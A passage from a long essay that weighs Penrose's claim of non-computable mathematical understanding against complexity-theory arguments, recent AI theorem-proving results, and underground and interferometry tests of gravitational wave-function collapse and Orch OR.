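Both of Penrose's arguments depend on the premise that people can know with mathematical certainty that their methods of proof, taken together, are sound. Without it, the first argument shows only that we do not use an algorithm we can know to be sound. In the second, I could no longer prove that if I am F, then F′ is sound, so F would not have to prove this either.

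Mathematicians have good reasons to trust their methods. Different proofs of the same result agree, computers can check long arguments, and engineers rely on the results. But a sound machine could have the same kind of evidence about itself. So this evidence doesn't show that we have the special, certain knowledge of our own soundness that the argument requires.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that people's behaviour could not show that they do something non-computable, because a person produces only a finite amount of output in a lifetime and some program could produce it all. Penrose replies that finite observations never single out one theory in any science. He adds that a program that stored replies to every possible conversation would be absurdly large, and its programmer would need to understand mathematics to fill in the right answers. This is a fair reply, but it means that Penrose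 has to show that his theory explains mathematicians' success better than the best computable theory, which would include learning, guesswork and the checking of proofs, and not just better than a huge table of answers.

The most impressive evidence would be a person who reliably decided P-sentences that no accepted axioms could settle, but even this would be hard to verify. If the person said that a computation never halts, running it could refute the answer but never confirm it. A later proof from accepted axioms would confirm the answer, but would also show that a machine could have found it. Mathematicians have no such record. They leave many questions open for centuries and disagree about which new axioms for set theory to accept.

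Penrose expects the evidence to come from physics instead. He points out that no experiment can directly show that nature is deterministic, but physicists can test a deterministic theory in other ways and then accept what it implies. A non-computable theory could gain support in the same way. He acknowledges that nobody has yet discovered the theory he has in mind. If someone did, and it passed its tests, a non-computable mind would become physically possible, but researchers would still have to show that brains use the new physics to do mathematics. Until such a theory is found, Gödel's theorem gives little reason to expect that such physics exists.

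## Do minds solve problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in time?

The argument by analogy with quantum computers needs an example of a task that minds perform but ordinary computers could not perform in a reasonable time. Penrose did not look for one, because he thought understanding was beyond computers however long they ran. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that people who deny that a computer could behave as intelligently as a person have to make a claim about time or memory, because it is easy to refute the claim that no computer could do so even with unlimited time and memory.

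### A table of every conversation

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson considers the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or program and tries to tell which it is. People often decide within seconds that they are dealing with someone conscious, so he assumes that no judge would need more than 10²⁰ bits of conversation. A table could in principle list every possible conversation up to that length and, beside each, what a particular person would say next. A program that looked up its replies in this table would pass the test. Because the table is finite, the program exists, and no theorem about non-computable functions can rule it out.

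The program's problem is size. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, and with 266 bits there are

2²⁶⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁸⁰,

which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. At eight bits per character, 266 bits is about 33 characters, the length of "Did you sleep well after the gig?" Most of the entries would be gibberish, but leaving those out does not help for long. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a table of sensible exchanges would reach the same size after about fifty words. For Aaronson's 10²⁰ bits, the number of entries has about thirty billion billion digits.

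Penrose objected that such a table could also contain false theorems, and that getting it right by chance is extremely unlikely. Aaronson replies that this changes the subject, because Penrose had promised a task that people can do and computers cannot, while his objection concerns what happens inside the computer, which computability theory does not address. Aaronson suggests that Penrose could have claimed instead that any program that passes the test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so no program could do much better than the table. If so, no computer that fits in the universe could simulate a person. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this claim, and mathematicians have little hope of proving it when they cannot yet prove that P and NP differ.

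The claim has to cover memory as well as time because finding an entry in the table takes only about as many steps as the conversation has bits. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that enough memory can reduce inference to a minimum.

The table's size also matters to the debate about what has a mind. Neither a brain nor any program we could run has room for the table, so both must produce their replies in some other way. Critics of John Searle have argued that a compact program could hold a long conversation only if it represented concepts, learned and reasoned. On this view, a small program would understand its replies, even though a table that gave the same replies would not. Aaronson finds the argument interesting but is reluctant to conclude that efficiency makes a system conscious. A functionalist would more naturally treat efficiency as evidence of a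 mind. Functionalists hold that a mind needs states with the right causal roles, and a program too small to store its answers is more likely to have them.

### Travelling salesmen, factors and pigeons

If people could quickly solve any NP-complete problem, that would strongly support the claim that they are too complex to simulate. Aaronson sees excellent reasons to think they can't. Factoring is in NP, so anyone who could solve NP-complete problems quickly could also quickly factor enormous numbers. Most people can work out that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few could find the factors of 1,591 nearly as easily, and computers are much better at factoring. Aaronson even doubts that the unaided mind can solve every problem in P, since some of the fast methods for solving these problems are very elaborate.

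The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, looks more promising for human beings. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips, and deciding whether any trip is shorter than a given length is NP-complete. But in experiments by psychologists such as James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod (1996), people shown maps with 10 or 20 cities drew routes by eye that were usually only a few per cent longer than the shortest one.

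Approximation is enough to explain this. For cities on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that an ordinary computer can find a route within any chosen percentage of the shortest in polynomial time. People may follow the outline of the cities and avoid crossing their own path. Computers can often find the exact answer too, and in 2006 a team found the shortest route through 85,900 points. If P and NP differ, NP-completeness implies only that no fast method finds the shortest route on every map. The experiments therefore give no evidence of a computation that ordinary hardware could not do.

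People might still be unusually good at special cases. Aaronson's example is that 1,001 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes, which a person can see by counting. We can also translate the problem into a long list of logical conditions and ask a program whether any arrangement satisfies them all. The programs in common use when Aaronson was writing tried one arrangement after another, and the number of steps they needed grew exponentially with the number of pigeons. But a program with rules for counting can also prove the result quickly, so the example shows a weakness in one family of programs. Anyone who thinks people have a lasting advantage in such cases would have to explain which patterns people notice and why no efficient program could detect them.

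Aaronson also raises, only as a possibility, the idea that human talents such as writing poetry have little to do with NP-complete problems. If writing great poems were harder than any problem in NP, no fast program could recognise a great poem, because if one could, composing great poems would be in NP.

### The tractable cognition thesis

Many scientific models of the mind seem to require it to solve intractable problems. Slides by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij (2018) include examples from planning, vision, grammar learning and belief revision. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), she defends the idea that computational tractability constrains human cognitive capacities. Brains are finite and people usually respond quickly, so a model that requires people to solve an intractable problem is probably wrong, and is not good evidence that brains have extraordinary computing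 power.

Several models often fit the same behaviour, and psychologists can use the thesis to help choose between them. Suppose that in one model people choose the most probable explanation of everything they have seen. Finding that explanation is intractable in general, but people might instead find a fairly good one, or find the most probable one only in the kinds of situation they normally meet. Experiments with simple cases may not distinguish these possibilities.

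Van Rooij also argues that polynomial time is too strict a test, because a problem can be intractable in general but manageable when one feature of the input is small. Suppose a host with 1,000 guests wants to remove at most ten people so that no two remaining guests are enemies. Checking every group of ten would mean checking about 3 × 10²³ groups. Instead, the host can pick any two enemies, one of whom must go, and try removing each in turn. The host repeats this with another pair after each removal but stops after ten removals, so there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, final lists to check. Computer scientists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable, because the exponential part of the running time depends only on the number of removals, not the number of guests. Van Rooij's version of the thesis allows models of this kind.

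*Tractability and the computational mind* reviews research on how people learn categories, understand sentences and reason about other people. In several cases, the polynomial-time version of the thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version succeeds. In one case of social reasoning, the problems people found hardest were not the most computationally complex, so complexity theory is at best an imperfect guide to what people find difficult.

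One could object that the thesis assumes brains are ordinary computers. If they were quantum computers, a model that required them to factor large numbers would be acceptable. But most of the disputed models involve problems at least as hard as NP-complete ones, which quantum computers probably can't solve quickly either. Psychologists would still need to look for approximations or restrictions on the input.

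These solutions leave open where such well-chosen shortcuts came from. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue that three popular proposals, including the idea that the mind has a toolbox of simple rules suited to its environment, move the intractable problem from the mind to evolution, which would have had to find the right tools. The worry is fair if the tools have to be the best possible, but to be selected they only have to work better than their rivals. Nobody can yet calculate how long evolution should take to produce a brain, and Aaronson says complexity theory is nowhere near being able to show whether four billion years is a reasonable time.

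### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist but take exponential resources to find. In 2024 van Rooij and five colleagues claimed to have proved a similar result about machine learning, that creating a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof and then criticises it. The learner receives examples of situations and of what people did in them. It must find a program A, no longer than some limit, such that

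Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all available behaviours, and B_s contains those that count as human-like in s. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies would be human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) can shrink as the descriptions of situations get longer, but no faster than polynomially. The learner doesn't have to succeed every time. These requirements seem very modest, so it would be striking if meeting them were intractable.

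The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives examples from some source, each pairing an input with a one-bit answer. Either a short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the computer has to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that a problem of this kind is NP-hard. A machine that could learn from any source would solve it easily, because one could give it the examples and check whether the program it found did better than chance. So if NP-complete problems cannot be solved quickly, no such machine can be fast.

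Guerzhoy objects that the proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample quickly, but its conclusion is about examples of human behaviour. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn from all such sources, and computer scientists had known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn. It does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. The mathematics would stay the same if we replaced "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the objects in a standard set of photographs", which neural networks learned to do years ago. The same reasoning would imply that no efficient method can learn to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average.

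Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can use. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and people writing English mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method suited to this structure might succeed on human behaviour even if it fails on other data, just as some neural networks learn far better from photographs than they would from random patterns.

Guerzhoy considers a possible repair. People can follow complicated procedures, such as encoding a message with a secret key, and nobody without the key could learn to predict the coded messages. But people usually need pencil and paper for this, and learning becomes easier if the data include their working. Leaving both the working and the key out of the data makes the problem artificially hard.

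The criticism seems right, though Guerzhoy does not claim it shows that learning human behaviour is feasible. Even a correct version of the theorem would not mean that minds have any special computing power. It would limit how engineers can find the right program, but not which hardware could run it. Someone who copied the organisation of a brain would not need to learn the program from examples of behaviour.

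### Litt and colleagues' case against a quantum brain

Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues argue in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (2006) that quantum computation is irrelevant to explaining thought. One of their reasons is that quantum states in neurons would not last long enough. Another is that there seems to be nothing for a quantum computer in the brain to do. They know of no evidence that brains can factor large numbers, or do anything of similar difficulty, as quickly as a quantum computer could.

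They also point out that an algorithm that is faster for very large inputs may be slower for ordinary ones. If one method takes 9,000 × n⁷ steps and another takes 2ⁿ, the second eventually becomes impractical, but it is quicker for inputs of size 2 to 53. At size 10, it needs 1,024 steps and the first needs 90 billion. Animals would have had to evolve a fragile quantum computer, and some way to correct its errors, for a benefit they might never notice.

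Litt and colleagues accept that quantum mechanics explains the chemistry of the brain, but argue that an explanation of the mind can leave it out, just as an explanation of flight can leave out the atomic bonds that make a bird's wing stiff and strong. Transistors are a closer comparison, since they depend on quantum effects, but engineers design them so that a programmer can ignore those effects. These comparisons illustrate the claim but don't prove it. If someone found a mental ability that depended on entanglement, an explanation of that ability would have to include entanglement.

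Hameroff replied in *The brain is both neurocomputer and quantum computer* that ordinary processing by neurons is compatible with quantum computation in the microtubules of their dendrites, so evidence of ordinary processing does not rule out quantum computation. He also questioned whether neurons alone can account for gamma synchrony, the 40-hertz rhythm that he associates with consciousness.

The first point is correct, but Litt and colleagues asked for something that ordinary processing cannot explain. Gamma synchrony is a poor candidate because networks of neurons that excite and inhibit one another can produce rhythms at this frequency. Even if the details remain uncertain, keeping time does not involve solving a hard computational problem. But the objection about speed does not address Penrose's claim about mathematical understanding.

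### Mathematics by machine

Finding proofs is a natural test of whether people have an advantage over computers. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length, in a suitable formal system, is NP-complete. Checking a proof is easy, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Mathematicians nevertheless find some very long ones. In 2011 Aaronson suggested that people might be better than computers at searches with meaningful structure, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem or designing faster algorithms.

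That advantage has shrunk quickly. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult maths problems that experts wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest part appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. By September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected and slightly smaller set. These problems have known answers, so solving them doesn't show that a system can do original research. But mathematicians have also started using AI in research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged some use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

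OpenAI has also tested its systems on unsolved problems. In May 2026 one of its models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August. In September the company claimed that a newer, unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to formalise and check it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied.

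On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis requires the stronger bound of 1/2, so it would remain open even if the proof is right.

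Mathematicians have checked only part of this work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised fourteen others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that by late November about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

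A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem follows from the axioms. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript says, and decide whether the result is interesting. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The start-up Axiom has taken a slower route, pairing each machine-checked proof with one that people can read, and has had papers accepted by journals, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

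It is also uncertain how independently OpenAI's model worked. The company says that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single system. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. He also wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve. But even if only the formalised results turn out to be correct, digital hardware has found, in hours or days, many proofs that mathematicians had looked for without success. These cases therefore do not support the idea that mathematical discovery needs a faster kind of hardware.

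### What mathematical performance leaves open

None of this directly refutes Penrose's argument. Every Lean proof establishes a theorem of a fixed formal system, and such theorems do not contradict his claim that no formal system includes everything people could come to understand.

The results do weaken Penrose's case as an explanation of what mathematicians do. He thought it implausible that learning and trial and error could produce the ability to do advanced mathematics without a non-computable form of understanding. Programs trained on examples and feedback now prove new theorems in many fields. They are far too small to be look-up tables, so whatever happens inside them must be general enough to deal with problems that nobody had solved before.

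Whether it amounts to understanding depends partly on what the word means. If understanding a proof means being able to adapt it, explain it and find its mistakes, we can test programs for these abilities, and the evidence so far is mixed. Some mathematicians found OpenAI's manuscripts hard to follow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage, according to Infobae, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he saw were better at citing earlier work. But a badly written manuscript can still contain a good idea, and human mathematicians also publish proofs that few colleagues can read.

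Penrose thinks understanding also requires conscious awareness. If awareness affects what a mathematician can do, Penrose should be able to name a task that programs without awareness will fail, and there are now fewer plausible candidates. If it doesn't, no proof by a machine counts against his theory, but success at mathematics is no longer evidence for it either.

A program could also prove theorems without feeling anything, so someone might accept that intelligence is tractable but say that consciousness is not. In their survey of objections to digital consciousness, Campero and colleagues include a version of this view in which consciousness is computable but would take a digital machine more than exponential time. They treat this as a practical difficulty rather than an impossibility. To make the view convincing, its supporters would need to explain what is being computed, why it is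 so hard, and why brains do it. If the extra computation made no difference to behaviour, natural selection could not have favoured it, and a brain that spent energy on it would have been at a disadvantage.

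## Does gravity collapse quantum states, and could collapse be non-computable?

Penrose expects the evidence for a non-computable mind to come from physics. That would require superpositions to collapse by themselves and something non-computable to influence which alternative survives. Physicists have begun to test the first claim, but the second is much harder to test, partly because Penrose has not proposed a law for it.

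### Why a superposition of masses might be unstable

The Schrödinger equation never turns a superposition into a single result, yet every measurement gives one. Penrose thinks gravity causes this collapse. In *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*, Penrose (2026) compares an object in two places at once to an unstable atomic nucleus. The nucleus has no exact energy, and by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the greater the uncertainty in its energy, the sooner it decays.

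An object in a superposition of two places curves space-time in two ways, and clocks near it run at slightly different rates in each. General relativity has no rule for matching the points of one space-time with those of the other, so no single definition of time covers both. Energy in quantum mechanics depends on how a state changes with time, so the object's energy is uncertain. Penrose estimates this uncertainty and gets a lifetime of ħ/E_G for the superposition.

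This argument gives a reason to expect a conflict between the two theories, but it doesn't prove that collapse resolves the conflict. A quantum theory of gravity might instead allow superpositions of space-times. Diósi derived the same lifetime from limits on how precisely anyone could measure a gravitational field, which makes the formula more interesting but doesn't show that it is correct.

Many physicists deny that physical collapse happens. In the many-worlds interpretation, every alternative continues to exist. In David Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions, and the wave that guides them never collapses. Other physicists treat the quantum state as a tool for predicting results, so collapse is just an update of the prediction. *Operationally induced preferred basis in unitary quantum mechanics* (2026), which also involves no collapse, predicts that massive molecules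 will lose their interference only through ordinary decoherence, with no extra effect from gravity. If any of these views is right, the process that Penrose believes underlies human understanding does not exist.

### The search for radiation under Gran Sasso

Diósi went further than Penrose by proposing an equation for how collapse happens. In his model, random gravitational noise slightly accelerates every particle, even one that isn't in a superposition. Charged particles emit radiation when they accelerate, so ordinary matter should emit very faint radiation. Physicists can therefore test the model indirectly by looking for this radiation, without having to put a heavy object in two places at once.

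The glow's strength depends on R₀, the width over which the model spreads each particle's mass. Some spread is necessary, because a point mass would have infinite gravitational self-energy and its superpositions would collapse instantly. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and stronger kicks, and the emission grows as 1/R₀³. Diósi later treated R₀ as an unknown constant for experiments to determine. Penrose prefers to set it to the width of the particle's own quantum state, so that it is no longer a free parameter. For the nuclei in a germanium crystal cooled with liquid nitrogen, this width is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

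Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for the radiation with a germanium cylinder eight centimetres long and eight across. They shielded it with copper and lead and placed it under about 1,400 metres of rock in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory. They searched for gamma rays with wavelengths longer than a nucleus but shorter than an atom. At these wavelengths, the 32 protons in a germanium nucleus act like one large charge and should emit 32², or 1,024, times as much radiation as a single proton.

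In 62 days of data, the detector recorded 576 events between 1 and 3.8 million electronvolts. A simulation of known radioactivity had predicted 506. For this apparatus, Diósi's equation predicts 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/R₀³ additional events, with R₀ in metres. With Penrose's value of R₀, this would be

1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/(5 × 10⁻¹²)³ ≈ 144,000 events.

No plausible error in the simulation could hide so many events. The 70 unexplained events are about three times the random variation expected in such a count, so the simulation probably missed some ordinary radiation. The team's analysis still allowed for the possibility that collapse caused them, and gave a 95% probability that R₀ is greater than 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about eleven times Penrose's value.

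Donadi and colleagues concluded that their experiment ruled out Penrose's proposal as it stood. Several members of the team have since described the result more cautiously. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the experiment excluded a combination of Diósi's equation and Penrose's choice of R₀. It did not test the lifetime formula itself, which predicts no radiation on its own.

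Later searches have raised the limit. Physicists use different conventions for the strength of the gravitational effect, so Curceanu and colleagues converted the results to a common one.

| Experiment | Material and photon energy | R₀ must exceed (95% level) |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso, 2021 | Germanium, 1,000–3,800 keV | 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |
| Majorana Demonstrator, 2022 | Germanium, 19–100 keV | about 0.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |
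| XENONnT, 2026 | Liquid xenon, 1–140 keV | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |

XENONnT is a dark-matter detector, also at Gran Sasso. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) had to account for the partial cancellation of X-rays with wavelengths about the size of an atom, which happens because electrons and protons have opposite charges. The paper also describes an upper limit on R₀ of roughly 10⁻⁷ metres. Above that limit, collapse would take longer than about a hundredth of a second, which is too slow to prevent people from ever seeing an object ten micrometres across in two places. Diósi's original equation could still be right if R₀ lies between the lower and upper limits. All three radiation searches also assume that the noise is equally strong at every frequency, so they may not rule out a version with weaker noise at high frequencies.

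### What the limit means for Orch OR

In 2022 Derakhshani, Diósi and three colleagues applied the Gran Sasso limit to Penrose and Hameroff's theory. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) reports that they considered two sizes of superposition. If each nucleus moves by only about its own width, as Penrose and Hameroff assume, a collapse after 25 milliseconds would need about 10²³ tubulins, but the brain contains only about 10²⁰. If whole tubulins move by about three nanometres, 10¹² would be enough, but the brain would have to keep them all in a single quantum state, which is far beyond anything achieved in a laboratory. The researchers called the theory "highly implausible" when combined with the simplest kind of gravitational collapse.

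McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, agrees with the calculation but points out that nobody had advocated the version it refutes. Penrose rejects Diósi's random kicks. He holds that when a superposition collapses, the object turns out to have been in the surviving position all along, so nothing jolts it. In his 2026 paper, he argues for this from relativity. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which events happen at the same time, so if one branch disappeared at a particular moment, some observers would find that the object was briefly in neither place. Penrose avoids this by making the outcome apply from the start of the superposition, so the object follows a smooth path and produces no heat or radiation.

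This reply is consistent with every radiation search, but Penrose has not yet given it an exact mathematical form. McQueen thinks it is reasonable to wait for better concepts, because the precise models have led to unwanted radiation and conflicts with relativity. He also suggests that Orch OR could use a collapse model that does not involve gravity as Diósi's does, such as continuous spontaneous localisation. That option has since become less attractive, because Aprile and colleagues have excluded the model's original parameter values.

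The reply also does not fix Hameroff and Penrose's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, which depends on nuclei having sharp positions. Penrose's own rule for R₀ uses the nucleus's actual spread, and nuclei in a warm protein are unlikely to have sharper positions than those in a cold germanium crystal. With the crystal's spread of five picometres, a 25-millisecond event would need more tubulins than the whole brain contains, even if collapse produced no radiation.

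### Putting heavier objects in two places

A direct test of the lifetime formula requires a superposition heavy enough to collapse quickly and isolated enough to survive ordinary decoherence. In 2003 Penrose and three colleagues proposed using a tiny mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms. Its superposition should last between 2 and 13 milliseconds, according to Donadi and colleagues. Nobody has yet isolated such a mirror well enough.

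Experiments with free-flying particles have used much less mass. *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (2025) describes interference of sodium lumps, each with more than 7,000 atoms and a mass of over 170,000 daltons, about as heavy as one and a half tubulins. If we treat such a lump as a uniform sphere, Penrose's formula gives its superposition a lifetime of roughly 2,000 years. The experiment therefore confirms quantum mechanics at a new scale but doesn't test the formula. Experimenters now want to reach millions of daltons, according to *Reflections on future problems in cluster science* (2026). Under the formula, a superposition of a one-million-dalton sodium sphere should still last about a century.

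Solid objects held in traps or mounted as oscillators may make it possible to test gravitational collapse sooner. *How Gravity Can Explain the Collapse of the Wavefunction* (2025) presents a different gravitational model, in which an object in superposition would need a mass of about 0.2 billionths of a gram to collapse in one second. Suitable oscillators currently stay coherent for only milliseconds. This model doesn't produce the random kicks that Diósi's does, so experimenters would have to create superpositions to test it.

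*Effective Repulsive Action of Gravitational Quantum Superpositions Under Postselection* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether gravity behaves quantum mechanically. The experiment needs an object of about 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms in a superposition at least 50 micrometres wide, lasting about a second. For a diamond sphere of that mass, Penrose's formula gives the superposition a lifetime of about a hundredth of a second. If the interference survived the full second, his formula would be wrong. If it disappeared, the experimenters would have to vary the mass, gas pressure and temperature to show that the cause was gravity and not ordinary decoherence.

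### Why random collapse would not be enough

Even if gravity causes collapse, the outcomes might be random, as they are in Diósi's model. Random outcomes do not allow a machine to compute any new function.

Suppose a machine tosses fair coins as it works and gives the right answer to each question with a probability of at least 2/3. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw and three colleagues proved that an ordinary Turing machine can compute the same answers without tossing coins. It simulates the original machine on every possible sequence of tosses, starting with the shortest, and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to each answer. Eventually one answer's total passes 1/2, and this must be the right answer because the wrong answers have a combined probability of at most 1/3. The method may be extremely slow.

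An endless series of coin tosses is almost certainly non-computable, meaning that no program would print exactly that series. But we can't use the tosses to answer questions. If we toss a coin to guess whether a program halts, we will be right half the time, and tossing again won't help us work out which guess is right.

The proof does not cover a coin that lands heads with a non-computable probability p. Suppose the kth binary digit of p is 1 if the kth program halts and 0 if it does not. A machine could then solve the halting problem by tossing the coin many times to estimate p. This would be slow, because finding the first k digits takes about 4ᵏ tosses, or a trillion for twenty digits. For collapse to provide the non-computability Penrose wants, either its probabilities must be non-computable like p or the individual outcomes must follow a non-computable rule.

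### What Penrose offers in support

Penrose expects collapse to follow a non-computable rule mainly because of his argument from Gödel's theorem. Critics have good reason to think that argument fails, and if it does, non-computable collapse loses most of its support.

He has also tried to show that such a law is at least possible. In *Shadows of the Mind*, he describes a toy universe whose state at each moment includes a set of shapes made of squares. Its next state depends on whether copies of these shapes could cover an infinite plane without gaps. The universe is deterministic, but no program can predict its whole future, because no algorithm can decide the tiling question for every set of shapes. Penrose also mentions Robert Geroch and James Hartle's suggestion that calculations in quantum gravity may require comparing four-dimensional spaces. No algorithm can decide in every case whether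 two such spaces have the same overall shape.

The toy universe shows that a law can be deterministic without being computable. Geroch and Hartle's suggestion gives a better reason to look for non-computability in quantum gravity, but physicists might find a way to do the calculations without comparing every pair of spaces. Neither implies that the outcome of collapse is non-computable.

Experiments on collapse don't test whether it is non-computable either. The radiation searches look for a side effect of the noise in Diósi's model, and the planned superposition experiments measure whether interference disappears and how quickly. The lifetime formula, which gives the time at which superpositions collapse, is computable. Physicists could confirm it very precisely and still not know what determines which state remains.

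### The wave equation and infinitely fine ripples

Pour-El and Richards's example from 1981 is more striking because it uses a familiar equation. A simplified version shows where the non-computable behaviour comes from. Imagine a spherical wave that starts at rest, with height f(r) at distance r from the centre, and travels one metre per second. After one second, the height at the centre is

f(1) + f′(1),

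where f′(1) is the slope of the starting shape one metre from the centre. A computer may be able to calculate the height of a shape everywhere, to any accuracy, without being able to calculate its slope.

To construct such a shape, run all programs a few steps at a time, and let a(n) be the number of the nth program to halt. Then add together infinitely many ripples:

f(r) = Σ 2^(−a(n)) × 2^(−n) × sin(2ⁿ(r − 1)).

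The nth ripple is never higher than 2^(−n), so a computer can find f(r) as accurately as we like by adding enough ripples. But the slope of the nth ripple at r = 1 is 2^(−a(n)), and these slopes add up to a number whose kth binary digit is 1 exactly when the kth program halts. Since f(1) is zero, this number is also the height of the wave at the centre after one second, so that height is non-computable even though the wave's starting shape is computable.

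No real material could hold this shape. The nth ripple has a wavelength of 2π/2ⁿ metres, which is smaller than an atom from the 36th ripple on. A wave with only the first 35 ripples has a computable slope, but its height at the centre may be quite wrong. If the third program halts very late, for example, its ripple is far too fine to include, yet leaving it out changes the height by 1/8. Random noise also makes the height unreliable, because a disturbance too small to notice can have a steep slope.

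Penrose noted in *The Emperor's New Mind* that the starting shape is not smooth enough to be a realistic physical field. Pour-El and Richards proved that the non-computability disappears if the closeness of two waves is measured by the energy of their difference, which depends on its slopes as well as its heights. Their example shows that a familiar equation does not guarantee computable behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect a non-computable device.

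### Synapses with infinitely many digits

Siegelmann's networks store the non-computable information in their connection strengths. Suppose the binary digits of one strength w, between 0 and 1, list the answers to the halting problem. The network doubles w. If the result is at least 1, the first digit is 1 and the network subtracts 1. Otherwise, the first digit is 0. Repeating these steps on the result gives each later digit in turn. An ordinary network can then use the digits to answer questions that no Turing machine could.

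Each doubling also doubles any error in w. If a synapse is accurate to one part in a million, the error is as large as the signal after twenty doublings, and the remaining digits are meaningless. A synapse a thousand times more accurate would give only ten more digits. Random noise during the calculation is even more damaging. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in 1998 that, with common kinds of noise, a network of fixed size can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could, which is less than a Turing machine can do.

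It is also unclear how the answers could get into the synapse. A computable learning process would produce a computable strength. A random process would almost certainly produce a non-computable strength, but the digits of that strength would be no more useful than coin tosses. So even a brain with perfect precision would need some other source of non-computable information.

### What could count as evidence

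A program could reproduce any finite list of results by storing it, so evidence for a non-computable process would require both a theory that specifies in advance what the process should do and experiments that agree with it.

Suppose someone found a law that described how to prepare a superposition for any program, so that it collapsed one way if the program halts and the other way if it does not. Experimenters could test the law on programs whose behaviour nobody knew yet. They could later confirm an answer of "halts" by running the program until it stopped, and some answers of "never halts" by finding a proof. Forty correct answers in a row would happen by luck about once in a trillion attempts.

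A sceptic could still suspect that the device was producing its answers by ordinary computation. The experimenters could respond by testing it on programs that run for longer and longer before they halt. If the device always answered in the same short time, a hidden computation would need more stored answers or cleverer shortcuts with every new batch. At some point, the non-computable law would be the better explanation, even though no finite number of trials could prove it.

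Until someone proposes a non-computable law of collapse, collapses that look random are not evidence for one, because standard quantum mechanics also predicts them. If physicists found a pattern in the collapses that a program could reproduce, it would be evidence of a computable law.

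## Can quantum states in neurons last long enough to matter?

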